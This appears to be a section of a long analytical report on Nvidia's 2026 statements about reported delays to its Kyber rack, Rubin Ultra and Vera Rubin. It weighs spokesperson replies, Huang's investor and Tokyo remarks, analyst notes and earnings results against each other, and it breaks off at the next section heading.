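A slide from Nvidia's March 2026 conference gives this reading some support. According to its caption in Mujtaba's article, the slide shows the Blackwell, Rubin and Feynman generations for 2024, 2026 and 2028. If the caption is complete, the slide had no separate year for Rubin Ultra or Kyber, so a spokesperson relying on it on July 6 could have called the roadmap intact even if Kyber were a year late. But Nvidia had given customers the 2027 date elsewhere and had not withdrawn it.

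The remaining possibility is that Nvidia had already changed its plans and was describing the new ones. Nvidia presumably shows its largest customers a confidential roadmap that is more detailed than the one it presents on stage. If, for instance, Nvidia had updated that roadmap in May to move Kyber to 2028 and drop two of Rubin Ultra's dies, it could have left the roadmap unchanged since then, and the spokesperson would have been telling the truth even if all five claims were correct.

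This reading fits the order of events that SemiAnalysis and others described, though it may sound legalistic. The reports of a two-die chip and the work on the NVL72x2 both came before the July thread. If the plans changed, they probably changed before SemiAnalysis wrote about Kyber, and the roadmap could be intact in the sense that it hasn't changed recently.

In ordinary conversation, though, someone who asks whether a rack will be a year late and hears that the roadmap is intact will conclude that the rack is on time. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, a meaning listeners infer because they assume the answer is relevant to the question. The speaker has not stated it and can later deny meaning it without contradicting themselves, so such a statement is convenient for a company whether or not its product is late.

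### How the coverage added a date

"Intact" means whole or undamaged, and a roadmap can be whole even after a date on it has moved. 李, 新浪网 and TechNews turned the word into "unchanged" in Chinese, and Li did the same in English for DIGITIMES. "Unchanged" is a stronger claim, because a roadmap has changed if a rack on it has slipped by a year. It is a natural translation, but it removes the ambiguity that Tom's Hardware had noticed.

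On July 7 the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried a news-agency report, *英伟达迅速否认Kyber延期传闻* (2026), which gave the spokesperson's answer and added a launch date. It explained that the answer meant Kyber would still launch in the second half of 2027, together with Rubin Ultra. The wording made it fairly clear that this explanation was the agency's own. *The Market Cap for Jensen Huang's Nvidia Climbs Past $5 Trillion*, Allmind's automated summary of an investor article, later attributed the date to Nvidia itself, which "says the roadmap remains intact with a launch window in 2H 2027".

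The date came from Nvidia's earlier announcements, but the question in July was whether it still held, and Nvidia had not repeated it.

XTB, however, wrote that Nvidia's representatives had assured Bloomberg that development of the system was going according to plan. That assurance would have been about Kyber specifically, and would have conflicted much more sharply with SemiAnalysis. But XTB did not quote Nvidia saying this, and Tom's Hardware got no similar assurance when it asked for more. Bloomberg may have heard more than others did, but XTB was more likely paraphrasing the same short answer.

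Wccftech's Mujtaba went furthest, writing that the rumors "hold no weight" and that those about Rubin Ultra looked "simply not true". His headline also quotes Nvidia as saying "Chip Roadmap Is Intact", but the version Tom's Hardware received doesn't include the word "chip". The word may have come from the headline account's post on X, "AI CHIP ROADMAP REMAINS INTACT", which he embedded in the article.

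If Nvidia had been talking about chips, the statement would have been weaker evidence about Kyber, since Rubin Ultra could ship on time in Oberon racks. Mujtaba nevertheless took it as refuting both the rack delay and the two-die chip, although the spokesperson had not mentioned the two-die design, which he had collected reports of in June. His other argument was that Blackwell and Rubin had gone into production after similar rumors. Even if that is right, those products did not depend on Kyber's midplane.

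It is still fair to call the answer a denial, though its wording committed Nvidia to much less than the headlines suggested. Tu's headline called it a denial, and Li described it as a denial that Kyber could slip to 2028. The spokesperson was answering reporters' questions about the SemiAnalysis report, so Nvidia must have expected people to read the reply as a rejection of that report. There is no sign that Nvidia asked anyone for a correction, and it would have little reason to object if customers kept planning for Kyber in 2027.

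### How much weight the statement can bear

It is not unusual for a company to answer a rumor in one line. In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Blackwell chips were overheating in racks of 72. The Star's *New Nvidia AI chips overheating in servers, the Information reports* (2024) shows that Nvidia replied to Reuters in two sentences, saying that it was working with cloud companies and that engineering changes were "normal and expected". A longer answer can help competitors and invites questions about the next rumor. At a publicly traded company, it also creates a specific promise that somebody may sue over. Nvidia could have had all these reasons to say little about Kyber even if the rack was on schedule.

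On Monday, Jordan Klein, an analyst on the trading desk at Mizuho Securities, called the report attention-seeking and pure noise. He said investors had already seen many stories about manufacturing problems delaying new Nvidia products. Both 东方财富网 and Zhitong Finance's *"The roadmap is intact!" NVIDIA quickly refutes rumors of delays* (2026) reported his comments.

Klein reasonably started from the track record of such stories, but neither outlet reported that he had any information about the midplane. A trading desk is also particularly interested in whether news should move a share price soon. A one-year delay to a rack due in late 2027 could still count as noise by that standard.

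东方财富网 cited a Taiwanese server supplier in support of Klein, although the supplier had only played down the consequences of a delay. In Zhitong Finance's report, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, similarly warned against reading too much into the rumors when judging Nvidia's long-term importance, and said the company had solved such problems before. He added that late deliveries could give the United States more time to deal with its shortage of electric power for data centers, which suggests he did not think Nvidia's answer had settled the matter.

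Nvidia was more specific in August 2025. After a research firm warned that Rubin might be late, Nvidia told Barron's and Seeking Alpha that the claims were false and that Rubin was on schedule, according to TrendForce (2025). That answer was also brief, but it named the product and addressed its timing. A wish to be brief can't explain why Nvidia left out both the rack and the year on July 6, because "Kyber is on track for 2027" is only six words. Legal caution might be the reason.

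A rough calculation gives an idea of how much to read into the omission. Suppose Nvidia would give a vague answer nine times out of ten if Kyber were late, and six times out of ten if it were on time. These figures are invented, but they allow for a strong habit of saying little. Someone who had thought a delay as likely as not would then update to:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The chance of a delay rises from 50 to 60 percent. If Nvidia had a stronger habit of being vague, it would barely rise. The wording is therefore weak evidence that Kyber was late, and it gave customers very little reason to think Kyber was on time.

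## What did Nvidia tell investors about Kyber, and what has it said since?

Huang answered the delay reports himself in the week of July 6, at private meetings with investors in California. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had organized the meetings as a non-deal roadshow, in which executives talk to large investors without selling shares. Huang came with Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, and Toshiya Hari, the head of investor relations, according to 鲍's Wallstreetcn article *英伟达路演*. 鲍 wrote that the meetings took place "this week", and 中财网's repost of the article, *黄仁勋亲赴大摩路演* (2026), appeared on Sunday, July 12.

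Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore then wrote a note about the meetings. Press reports on the note mostly covered demand. Moore described the mood as positive and relayed management's message that growth would keep accelerating even as quarterly revenue approached $100 billion. TechNews' *輝達破除 Rubin Ultra 延遲傳聞* (2026) summarized the message as growth that was "accelerating and diversifying".

By 鲍's account, Huang denied that Rubin Ultra would slip to 2028, and Moore wrote that it would still ship in 2027. Moore also reported that Nvidia had changed some of the rack designs and was replacing the original Kyber design with a "better" one that might support a larger scale-up domain. Moore added that 800-volt power and the optical links between racks were on schedule.

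Within days of the spokesperson saying "Our roadmap is intact", an analyst who had just met Nvidia's management told clients that Nvidia was replacing the rack in question. This is the most specific information about Kyber to come from anyone close to Nvidia in July, and it is hard to reconcile with the headlines, which were about Huang's denial.

### Huang's words and Moore's

Meetings like these usually have no public transcript, and banks write such notes for their clients. The public knows Huang's remarks only through journalists' summaries of how Moore understood them, so the evidence is second-hand at best. The fullest press account is in Chinese, so even the word "better" is an English translation of a Chinese translation of what Moore wrote.

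The accounts also disagree about who said what. *黄仁勋：英伟达季度收入逼近千亿美元，Rubin Ultra架构未延期* (2026), a July 13 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the same note.

| Statement | Speaker, according to 鲍 | Speaker, according to IT之家 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra will not slip to 2028 | Huang | Huang |
| Rubin Ultra will ship in 2027 | Moore | Huang |
| The original Kyber design is giving way to another | Moore, from the context | Moore |
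| 800-volt power and optical links between racks are on schedule | Moore, from the context | Moore, from the context |
| The change is an optimization of the architecture | Moore or 鲍 | Moore or IT之家 |

The disagreement over the 2027 date probably matters little. Rubin Ultra was due in the second half of 2027, so if Huang denied that it would slip to 2028, he effectively said it would ship in 2027. Neither account attributes any remark about Kyber to Huang himself, which matters more. He may have told the investors that Nvidia was replacing the rack, Kress may have told them, or Moore may have inferred it from several answers and what he already knew.

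The two accounts are also not independent, since both ultimately depend on Moore and IT之家 goes through the note in almost the same order as 鲍 did a day earlier. Where they differ, 鲍 is more careful. He wrote that the new design "might" support a larger computing domain, whereas IT之家 wrote that its purpose was to support larger clusters. Nvidia can enlarge a cluster with any rack by adding more domains, so only a larger domain would improve on what Kyber was supposed to do.

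Moore's exact English would help show whether Nvidia was revising the Kyber rack and keeping its name, or dropping Kyber altogether. The word "evolving" would suggest a revision, while a statement that another design was replacing Kyber would suggest Nvidia was dropping it. The Chinese phrase, roughly "the original Kyber rack plan is being replaced", fits the second reading better but could mean either.

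Moore had reasons to present Nvidia favorably. He rated the stock "overweight", meaning that he recommended holding more of it than usual, and called it his top pick among chip companies. His price target of $288 was about 42 percent above the July 9 closing price. Banks also value access to executives such as Huang. These are reasons to discount the reassuring parts of the note, such as the claim that the change was merely an improvement. They also make the news about Kyber more credible, since an analyst who wanted to reassure clients had little reason to invent a change of rack.

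Regulation FD, a US securities rule, generally forbids a listed company to give selected investors important information that it has not made public. If Nvidia's executives disclosed at a private meeting that they were replacing Kyber, they presumably thought the change was not important in the legal sense, which depends on what matters to a reasonable investor. They may well have been right, since Nvidia could sell the same chips in other racks and earn nearly as much. But the change would be important to a customer who had designed a building around Kyber.

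### The chip and the rack

According to 鲍, the rumor Huang denied was that Rubin Ultra would ship in 2028. SemiAnalysis had not claimed that. It had reported a delay to the Kyber rack and expected Nvidia to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in the meantime. Between the July 5 thread and the investor meetings, the reported rack delay had become a rumored chip delay, which was much easier to deny.

Huang and SemiAnalysis could therefore both be right. Huang will have kept his word if a customer receives an Oberon rack of Rubin Ultra packages in October 2027, even if Nvidia never ships a Kyber rack.

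The headlines left out this distinction. 鲍's headline was that Rubin Ultra was not delayed, and TechNews' was that Nvidia had dispelled rumors of a Rubin Ultra delay. A reader who remembered only that "Nvidia's next AI system" was supposed to be late would have concluded that Huang had refuted SemiAnalysis. But the sentence on Kyber, further into the coverage, showed that Moore had partly confirmed its report. He reported that the rack Huang had shown on stage was no longer the plan, though he did not confirm the 2028 date or the trouble with the midplane.

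Neither account of Moore's note mentions dies. Huang's reported denial would therefore be consistent with the two-die chip that SemiAnalysis had reported, as long as Nvidia sold it as Rubin Ultra in 2027.

### What the better design might be

Neither account gives a name for the new design, the number of packages it would join, or a date. Moore mentioned 800-volt power and optical links in the same passage, which narrows the options a little.

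The least dramatic possibility is that Nvidia revises Kyber. It had already rebuilt the rack once, between the 2025 and 2026 prototypes, and Patel and colleagues expected another redesign before Rubin Ultra shipped. A version with an easier midplane or cables in some places would still need 800 volts. It could also support a larger domain if Nvidia joined two racks, as in the "NVL288" that SemiAnalysis discussed in March.

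Moore might instead have meant the NVL576, which joins eight Oberon racks with optical links. Its domain is four times as large as Kyber's, and it needs the links between racks that he said were on schedule. But Nvidia had announced the NVL576 alongside Kyber in March, so it would be odd to call it a replacement. Nvidia would then be withdrawing the Kyber option without offering customers anything new. Oberon also distributes power inside the rack at 54 volts, so this possibility does not explain why Moore brought up 800 volts.

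Another possibility is a rack that Nvidia had not yet shown, with Kyber's 800-volt supply but a different way of connecting the GPUs. This would fit the passage best but has the least evidence, because it assumes that two items in a press summary describe one machine. They may just have been two things that investors asked about.

A "larger domain" is not necessarily a more powerful one, either. The original Kyber would have joined 144 packages with four dies each. If Nvidia did go back to two dies per package, a rack or pair of racks would need 288 packages to hold the same amount of silicon:

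144 × 4 = 288 × 2 = 576 dies

Such a domain would be twice as large as Kyber's if counted in packages, as Nvidia has done since March, but the same size if counted in dies. The accounts don't show that Nvidia was planning this, but the possibility is a reason to wait for the die count before calling a larger domain an improvement.

Moore's statement on power seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis's mid-June view that large-scale shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt equipment had moved to 2028. "On schedule" should mean 2027, based on Nvidia's public date, but neither account gives a year.

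### Could it be an improvement without being a delay?

IT之家 described the change as an optimization of the system architecture that left the product roadmap unchanged. 鲍 said the product timetable had not changed in substance. Both descriptions can be checked against what a customer could have expected after the March conference.

By that standard, a replacement would count as an improvement rather than a delay only if it arrived with Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, connected at least 144 packages, was on sale in normal quantities, and worked in the buildings that customers were preparing for Kyber.

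Moore's note, as reported, settles none of these points. The accounts give the 2027 date for Rubin Ultra but no date for the new rack. They mention a larger domain only as a possibility and include no quantities. The remark about 800 volts is mildly encouraging for customers who had ordered the electrical equipment, since it suggests the new design would use that equipment.

The timing is tight, since Nvidia had between 12 and 18 months from the July meetings to get a different design into production by the end of 2027. Nvidia had exhibited a Kyber prototype in March 2025, more than two years before the rack was due, and 16 months later SemiAnalysis reported that the midplane was still hard to make. Nvidia could plausibly meet the deadline with a revised Kyber that reuses the sleds, cooling and power supply. Meeting it with a rack that has a new way of connecting 144 or more GPUs would be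 fast, unless Nvidia had started well before July. It may have, since SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had already developed and abandoned one stopgap.

If the new rack comes in 2028, both SemiAnalysis's account of a delay and Moore's account of an improved design will be accurate. Companies often improve a product because they can't make the first version on time, so customers get a better product later than planned.

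Even if a replacement arrived on time, Nvidia could not keep to all of its March plan, because it would have to redesign the NVL1152, the machine of eight Kyber racks it had announced for Feynman. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) noted that the reported delay came only three months after Huang demonstrated Kyber on stage, though the gap was closer to four. A customer who started planning in March would have had less than four months before Nvidia, by Moore's account, was working on something else.

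In July, nobody outside Nvidia could verify the claim of "improvement, not delay." The public evidence made it a fair description of the chip's date but didn't support it for the rack's.

### August: a forecast that covers 2027

Nvidia reported its next quarterly results on August 26. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, Huang said Nvidia had never given a forecast a year in advance. Kress then forecast growth of roughly 70 percent for fiscal 2028. The Next Web calculated that this would mean close to $690 billion in revenue.

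Fiscal 2028 runs from about February 2027 to January 2028, so it covers the whole period when Rubin Ultra and Kyber were due. Moore had forecast growth of 52.4 percent for what appears to be the same year. It would be strange for Nvidia's management to start forecasting a year ahead, and to forecast more growth than Moore, a friendly analyst, if it expected serious trouble with its 2027 products.

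But the forecast is very weak evidence about Kyber. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026) reported that Kress called Nvidia "supply constrained" and said it could otherwise double its revenue in the coming year. When a company can sell everything it makes, the design of the rack has little effect on sales. Nvidia could sell the 144 packages meant for one Kyber rack in two Oberon racks instead, though it might lose some revenue from Kyber's switches and any premium for the larger domain.

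Kyber would also have contributed little revenue in its first months. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first big quarter, a record debut according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If Kyber had a debut of that size late in 2027, it would account for about 3 percent of $690 billion:

20 ÷ 690 ≈ 0.03

Nvidia could come close to the forecast without Kyber that year, particularly if most of the chips went into Oberon racks. The same is true of the higher figure of about 75 percent that Nvidia announced in November. Investors had good reason to find these numbers reassuring, but customers waiting for a larger domain learned nothing from them.

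### November: dates for the chips

Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026, that Huang had resigned as chief executive, effective immediately, and that Kress would serve as interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. In the same release, Harvey Jones, the new chair, wrote that the board expected the "product roadmap to continue without interruption".

Jones was reassuring people about the succession, and there is no sign that he had Kyber in mind. Like the spokesperson's statement in July, his doesn't rule out a roadmap on which Nvidia had already replaced Kyber or moved it to 2028.

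Five days later Kress led the earnings call for the quarter. CBINEWS's *黄仁勋离开后的首场财报会* (2026), apparently a Chinese version of Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026), describes a roadmap with Vera Rubin Ultra "next year" and Feynman in 2028. That matches the 2025 dates and what Huang reportedly told investors in July. The columnist summarizes the roadmap in the same sentence as Kress's remark that supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, so she may have given the dates herself, or the columnist may have added them from earlier announcements.

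In either case, the dates are for generations of chips. The column gives no rack, domain size or die count for Rubin Ultra, so a two-die version in an Oberon rack would fit it as well as a four-die version in Kyber. Nvidia featured the Vera Rubin NVL72 prominently in its results release, as one would expect for the rack it was selling.

The columnist nevertheless advised companies that nothing they had ordered or planned for the next 18 to 24 months had changed. Counted from November 2026, that covers all of 2027 and much of 2028, the whole period in dispute. The advice is sensible for companies buying Vera Rubin, but for those that had planned on Kyber in 2027, it goes further than anything in the column's account of the call, and Moore's note suggests otherwise.

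Kress did say that co-packaged optics were in volume production. According to the column, the first large-scale proof was an installation by the cloud company Lambda, announced that week at the supercomputing conference SC26. This seems to count against SemiAnalysis's June warning that mass production might not begin until 2028 or 2029.

The two may have been talking about different products. The column mentions co-packaged optics while discussing Nvidia's networking business, which suggests the optics are for switches in the slower network between domains. The NVL576 needs optics for the NVLink connections inside a domain, which go through different switch chips. Success with optics between domains makes success inside them more likely, because attaching optical parts to a chip poses similar problems in both cases and the factories gain experience, but it does not show that Nvidia can ship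 an NVL576 in quantity in 2027. SemiAnalysis had also forecast that 2027 shipments would fall short of the market's expectations, which can happen even after volume production has begun.

Nvidia announced the Rubin HPC at SC26. It is a GPU for scientific simulation, with a new version of NVLink and more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the ordinary Rubin. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) gave its shipping date as 2028. The Rubin HPC is a separate product from Rubin Ultra, so this date is not evidence that Rubin Ultra is delayed, and headlines about "Rubin in 2028" could refer to either chip.

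Nvidia's May 2025 post giving 2027 as the date for Kyber was still online in November, which is only weak evidence that the date had not changed, because companies seldom correct old posts.

By then, the uncertainty had become a bigger problem for customers. Kress said on the November call that when Nvidia decides who gets its scarce systems, it first checks whether the customer will have the land, power and building ready in the quarter when the equipment ships. A customer who wants Rubin Ultra in late 2027 has to pass that test, and the electrical preparations depend on the rack. Nvidia presumably tells its largest customers privately which rack to build for. A smaller company relying on the public record would have had Moore's second-hand remark that 800-volt power was on schedule, but no name for the rack that would use it.

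## What did Huang deny in Tokyo, and did the Vera Rubin volumes follow?

Huang gave Nvidia's third answer in Tokyo on Wednesday, July 15, 2026, within days of his private remarks to investors about Rubin Ultra. Bloomberg reported the exchange, and most other outlets relied on its account. *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026) places it at a developer event. Webull's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Dismisses Vera Rubin Hardware Delay Report* mentions a talk on how Nvidia could help Japan's AI ambitions, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huang spoke to reporters on the sidelines. These accounts are consistent if he gave the talk and then took questions.

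Huang told the reporters that the reports were "not true" and added, "Vera Rubin is already in production. Giant amounts of production incoming." According to 杨 in *黄仁勋回怼SemiAnalysis的产品延期论，称英伟达Vera Rubin将按计划向客户交付*, he also indicated that customers would get the systems on schedule, but he gave no timetable.

The press accounts do not quote the question Huang was answering, so it is unclear which reports he meant. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Rips Apart The "Chip Delay" Narrative*, wrote that somebody asked about chip delays. Tom's Hardware prints the first part of the answer as "[The reports about Vera Rubin delays are] not true", where the square brackets mark the subject as an editor's addition. In 杨's Chinese version, Huang says only "these reports".

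By 杨's account, Bloomberg linked Huang's answer to a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia's next-generation server rack was delayed because a special circuit board was hard to make. The Miami Herald's *Nvidia's Rubin reassurance protects a much bigger AI bet* likewise describes Huang as rejecting reports about the board. That board is the Kyber midplane, which the Oberon racks of 2026 do not have. Huang responded to SemiAnalysis's report about a rack for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, by giving the production status of a different rack, due in 2026.

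The mismatch was easy to miss because "next-generation" could describe either product. Customers were still mostly buying Blackwell in July 2026, so Vera Rubin was the next generation of chips, and Kyber was the next generation of rack. In 杨's headline, Huang hits back at SemiAnalysis by promising Vera Rubin on schedule, as if SemiAnalysis had said Vera Rubin would be late. Tom's Hardware did notice the mismatch, pointing out that Huang had not addressed the Kyber delay, "or perhaps he wasn't asked".

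Mujtaba took the Tokyo answer as confirming Nvidia's earlier denial of both the chip and the rack rumors. But in the same article he wrote that people were still discussing whether Rubin Ultra would ship with four dies or two. Ten days earlier he had thought the Rubin Ultra rumors were untrue.

### The other delay report

There is an innocent explanation for the mismatch. On July 14, the day before Huang spoke, a report appeared about Vera Rubin itself. John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, had written that the rollout seemed to be slightly delayed. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026), which took the note from Investing.com, lists two causes.

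One problem was the heat lid, the metal cover on top of a chip package that protects the dies and passes their heat to a liquid-cooled plate above it. The lid has to touch the dies evenly, because even a small gap leaves a hot spot, which forces the chip to run slower or may make it fail. Benzinga does not describe the fault in Rubin's lid, but fixing this kind of problem usually means changing the lid, the material under it or the way the factory attaches it, and then testing again.

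The other was memory from the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. Each Rubin package carries stacks of HBM4, the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor dies. Before Nvidia accepts a supplier's stacks in volume, it tests whether they hold their speed at working temperature over time. Vinh reported that this process, called qualification, was running late for SK Hynix. A package can't ship with a stack missing, so late memory delays finished GPUs even when the processor dies are ready. But Nvidia also buys memory from other companies. Kress mentioned three main suppliers on the August earnings call, according to *营收翻倍、数据中心暴涨117%，英伟达还能狂奔多久？* (苏, 2026), so trouble at one of them would be more likely to reduce the early volume than to stop it.

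Vinh did not expect the delay to cost Nvidia much. He thought the company would ship more B300s (Blackwell Ultra GPUs) in place of the missing R200s (Rubin GPUs). Demand was well above supply, so customers who couldn't yet get Rubin would probably take Blackwell Ultra instead. He raised his price target for Nvidia's shares from $310 to $330 in the same note, and he still expected Rubin Ultra to start contributing in late 2027.

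Two rumors were circulating when Huang took questions, one about Kyber in 2027 and one about Vera Rubin in 2026. If a reporter asked about "the delays" or about chips, it was reasonable for him to talk about Vera Rubin, the product he was about to sell. Mujtaba's version of the question supports this reading. But Bloomberg put the answer next to the circuit-board report, and Nvidia had been fielding questions about that report for nine days, so Huang almost certainly knew about it and could have added a sentence about Kyber. Without the exact wording of the question, it is impossible to tell whether he avoided the subject or wasn't asked about it.

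His answer did not quite contradict Vinh either. A product can be in production and still reach customers a few weeks late, and "incoming" does not specify a date. The remark about delivery on schedule comes closer to a denial, but the public has only a paraphrase of it.

### What "in production" had meant since January

By then, Nvidia had been describing Vera Rubin as in production for more than six months. Tom's Hardware noted that Huang's comment repeated what was already known, since Nvidia had confirmed production in January and the first samples in February. Companies normally send out samples before they manufacture in volume, so this order makes sense only if "production" in January meant that factories were making the chips, not that finished racks were about to ship.

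A system like this goes through several stages, and people in the industry use the word "production" for at least three of them.

The first is making and testing the silicon. In August 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the Rubin chips were "in fab", meaning a factory was processing the first wafers, and volume production was on schedule for 2026. Later that year the chips were back in Nvidia's labs. Huang said that perhaps 20,000 people were working on "bring-up", which means switching on and debugging the new parts, first the silicon and then the systems and software. In the same remarks, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*, he promised delivery around the third quarter of 2026.

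At the CES trade show in early January, Huang announced that the chips were in production and that customers would deploy them in the second half of the year, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported. He used the phrase "full production". But RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* (2026) adds that AI companies were testing the chips in Nvidia's own labs at the time, which is a long way from having them installed.

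The next stage is engineering racks, early complete machines that customers use to check that their software, cooling and power supply work. Microsoft, Dell and CoreWeave were running some by June 1, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says “Useful AI Has Arrived” as Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*. These racks are few and may still change.

Then the factories that assemble the racks do a trial run of the final design to test the assembly line. Wccftech (2026), citing the newspaper Economic Daily, reported that the trial would take place in June, with first shipments from July to large American cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Production in the everyday sense, with the same rack coming off the line week after week, begins only after the trial. Chips reach that point months before racks do, because manufacturers still have to mount them on boards, build the trays,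 connect thousands of cables and test the whole machine.

The Miami Herald article noted the day after Huang spoke that, once a system is produced, deploying it in large numbers also takes power, cooling and networks at the customer's site.

| Date in 2026 | How Nvidia described Vera Rubin | What customers had |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | "full production" | Chips to test in Nvidia's labs |
| March | "in full production" | Samples, since February |
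| May 31 | "ramping into full production" | Engineering racks at a few companies |
| July 15 | "already in production" | Engineering racks, with first shipments reportedly due that month |
| August 26 | "now in full production" | Racks running at five named cloud companies |
| November 17 | "has shipped" | Racks that anyone can rent from Oracle |

The wording barely changed between January and August, although customers' situation changed a great deal. The new part of Huang's statement in Tokyo was "giant amounts". The statement was true, but it would have been about as true in January.

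Even a large supply would not reach every customer at once. Digi Power X, a small data-center company, committed $35 million to Vera Rubin systems in early June, just after Nvidia announced the ramp into full production. Benzinga reported that the company expected to begin installing them in the first quarter of 2027, depending on Nvidia's production timeline.

### August: shipments, but no revenue figure

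Nvidia next reported results on August 26, for the quarter that ended on July 26. In the release, Nvidia (2026) named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius as partners with Vera Rubin racks running. Huang called the platform "now in full production", but the release's highlights described it as "ramping into full production", probably because they summarized announcements from earlier in the quarter.

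The release gave no revenue or unit figure for Vera Rubin. Data-center revenue had grown 18 percent in three months to $89.0 billion, and 苏 attributes most of that growth to Blackwell Ultra. Vinh had predicted this for a period in which Rubin was late, but it would also be expected if Rubin was on time, since Nvidia had never planned to ship much of it before the fall.

Production shipments had begun by then, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026), a digest of the August results and call. Nvidia's November release listed the start of NVL72 shipments among the events of the quarter that began on July 27. If both are right, the first production racks shipped between July 27 and August 26. That is slightly earlier than Nvidia's May promise of "this fall" and fits the third-quarter delivery Huang had mentioned in 2025, but it is perhaps a few weeks later than the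 July date in the Economic Daily report.

According to 苏, Kress also said on the August call that Nvidia had purchase orders from all the major hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies), AI clouds and server makers, and that it expected Vera Rubin to go from first units to full volume faster than any previous product in its history.

### November: the first big quarter

By November 17, when Nvidia reported on the quarter that ended on October 25, the evidence was much better. Vera Rubin had brought in $20 billion, as Shilov reported, out of data-center revenue of $107.6 billion:

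20 ÷ 107.6 ≈ 0.19

Vera Rubin had only just started shipping, but it brought in almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue. It accounted for all of the $18.6 billion increase in that revenue from the previous quarter. The rest of the data-center business brought in about $87.6 billion, close to the previous quarter's data-center total of $89.0 billion.

The figure is in dollars, so the number of machines it represents is harder to work out. 苏 reports that Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin data center. At that rate, $20 billion corresponds to half a gigawatt. Mujtaba describes a Vera Rubin site that Nvidia announced during Huang's visit to Japan, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs in NVL72 racks and 140 megawatts of capacity. That is about 382 racks. Half a gigawatt would be three or four such sites, or roughly 100,000 GPUs in 1,400 racks.

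This estimate is rough. Kress's figure covers everything Nvidia sells for data centers, including networking, so the number of GPUs would be higher if early buyers took mostly racks. Some of the buyers are also server makers, so part of the revenue may come from parts not yet built into working racks by October. Still, a thousand or more racks' worth of equipment is a large amount for the first quarter.

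Nvidia called this "the fastest product ramp in the company's history" in its release, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces. Nvidia did not explain how it measured speed. If it counted revenue, the comparison favors Vera Rubin, because Nvidia now earns 60 percent more per gigawatt than the $25 billion Kress gave for Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia could therefore set a revenue record while installing fewer gigawatts of computing capacity than in an earlier ramp. The claim is believable, but it may not refer to the number of racks.

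The list of deployments is mixed evidence. The November release names the same five cloud companies with racks running as the August one, and adds that SpaceXSI's would come online soon. The more informative change is that Oracle had made Vera Rubin NVL72 systems generally available and Google had done the same with its Vera Rubin-powered A5X service. This means ordinary customers can rent the machines, which a cloud company doesn't usually offer while it has only a few test racks.

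CBINEWS adds that hyperscalers needed about a month to put Vera Rubin into production, half the time Grace Blackwell had taken. This is a third use of "production", which here appears to mean that the customer is running real work on the machine. That is the last stage after chip manufacturing and the one that matters most to the buyer.

In July the Miami Herald article advised investors to watch for Rubin revenue, firm delivery dates and customer deployments. By November Nvidia could show revenue and deployments. Huang had attached no date or number to his promise of "giant amounts", so it could not strictly be broken, but a reasonable person who heard it in July would accept that Nvidia had kept it.

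### Was KeyBanc wrong, then?

Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, plus or minus 2 percent, and reported $115.8 billion. That rules out a delay serious enough to hurt total sales, but not the slight delay with little financial effect that Vinh had predicted.

Blackwell sales also held up well. If $87.6 billion of data-center revenue came from products other than Vera Rubin, Nvidia can't have been replacing the old generation very quickly. That would fit Vinh's theory that Nvidia would ship B300s where it lacked R200s. But customers wanted more GPUs of every kind than Nvidia could make, so Blackwell would probably have sold just as well without any problem at SK Hynix. Only Nvidia's internal shipping plan from the spring would show whether Vera Rubin fell short. If the plan had called for $25 billion of Vera Rubin in the quarter, for example, $20 billion would be a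 shortfall even though it was a record.

Problems with the heat lid and the memory could have delayed Nvidia by a few weeks in July and August without showing up in quarterly figures, but a delay of a whole quarter is very hard to reconcile with those figures. Nvidia began shipping by the date it had announced, so customers who had planned around its public schedule had little reason to complain, whatever happened inside the supply chain.

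### Why a good start for Vera Rubin leaves Kyber open

The doubts about Vera Rubin turned out to be minor at most. But Nvidia's November results are almost no evidence for or against SemiAnalysis's main claim, because every NVL72 that Nvidia shipped was an Oberon rack. Nvidia could have sold any number of them without its suppliers making a usable Kyber midplane.

The reasons for Rubin's fast start don't apply well to Kyber either. On the August 2025 call, Nvidia had described Rubin as its third generation of NVLink racks, "with a mature and full scale supply chain". The assemblers had already built the rack for Blackwell, and the cloud companies had learned to install and cool it. That experience probably explains much of the drop in setup time to about a month. Kyber has a new board, upright sleds and a different power supply, so factories and customers would have to learn much of this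 again.

Nvidia reached high volume quickly, which makes it somewhat more credible when it says it can solve a manufacturing problem, but skill at assembling racks does not make Kyber's midplane easier to laminate.

In Nvidia's November release, Kress went a little further than the July spokesperson, saying, "Vera Rubin is off to an explosive start, our roadmap is on track." Unlike "intact," "on track" suggests timing, but it leaves out Kyber and the year.

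## What would be lost if Rubin Ultra shipped without Kyber in 2027?

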